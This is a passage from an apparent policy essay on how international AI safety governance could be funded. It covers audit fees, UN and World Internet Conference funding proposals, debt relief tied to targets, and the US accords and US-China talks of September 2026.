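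Fees could cover part of the budget. Curl suggests that about 45 AI companies might each pay $200,000 a year for compulsory audits, or $9 million in total. That could pay for a small scientific panel, but it is less than 2% of a $500 million fund. The organisation should choose the auditors, rather than the companies being audited, to avoid the conflict of interest that the CDM's auditors had.

The UN's Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, shows how voluntary contributions can fall short. At COP31 in November 2026 it received $50.2 million in new pledges, a sixth of its annual target, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Spain promised more than half of that, while the US, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia promised nothing.

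### What governments have offered so far

The United Nations has done the most work on a fund for AI, but that fund would build capacity, not cover the costs of safety measures. An advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres recommended it in 2024. In 2025, at the request of governments, Guterres submitted a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing.

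No government appears to have pledged anything close to that amount. A related initiative, Current AI, started with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies at the Paris summit in 2025, but it supports public-interest AI projects and does not compensate countries for restraint. Some of what the UN fund would buy could also help a country test models.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, goes further in linking money to responsibility. The researchers from Beijing and Cambridge who led the work propose that a country's duties should depend on its level of development, technical capacity and existing institutions. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and the countries those models affect would have a right to supervise. The researchers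 also object that developing countries carry heavy compliance costs with little say over the rules.

It suggests paying for capacity through special AI development funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, bonds, and joint investment with private companies. Creditors could also cancel some of the debt of countries that met agreed targets. For example, a country that owed $100 million might have $5 million written off once its new incident-reporting office passed an inspection. This would reward results without a new international fund, but creditors would bear the cost, and it would do nothing for a poor country that had borrowed little.

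The World Internet Conference gives no amounts or formula for contributions. Its principle of differentiated duties would fit a charge based on frontier compute better than one based on national income, because the principle assigns responsibility for frontier risks to those who build the models. Under a compute-based charge, the US would pay most of the bill, and China would pay more as its own industry grew.

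The agreements of September 2026 do not appear to include any money for other countries. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and the companies would presumably pay for their own audits. A few days earlier, the US and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios). Published accounts of that agreement mention no joint fund or compensation.

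The two governments could still discuss costs at the talks, since they would be the largest contributors under the UN scale. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. Congress would be unlikely to give $110 million a year to a fund that American officials could describe in those terms, and even less likely to approve a levy on four of the country's largest companies to pay for it. Money for testing agencies abroad, with American experts on the governing board, might be easier to defend.
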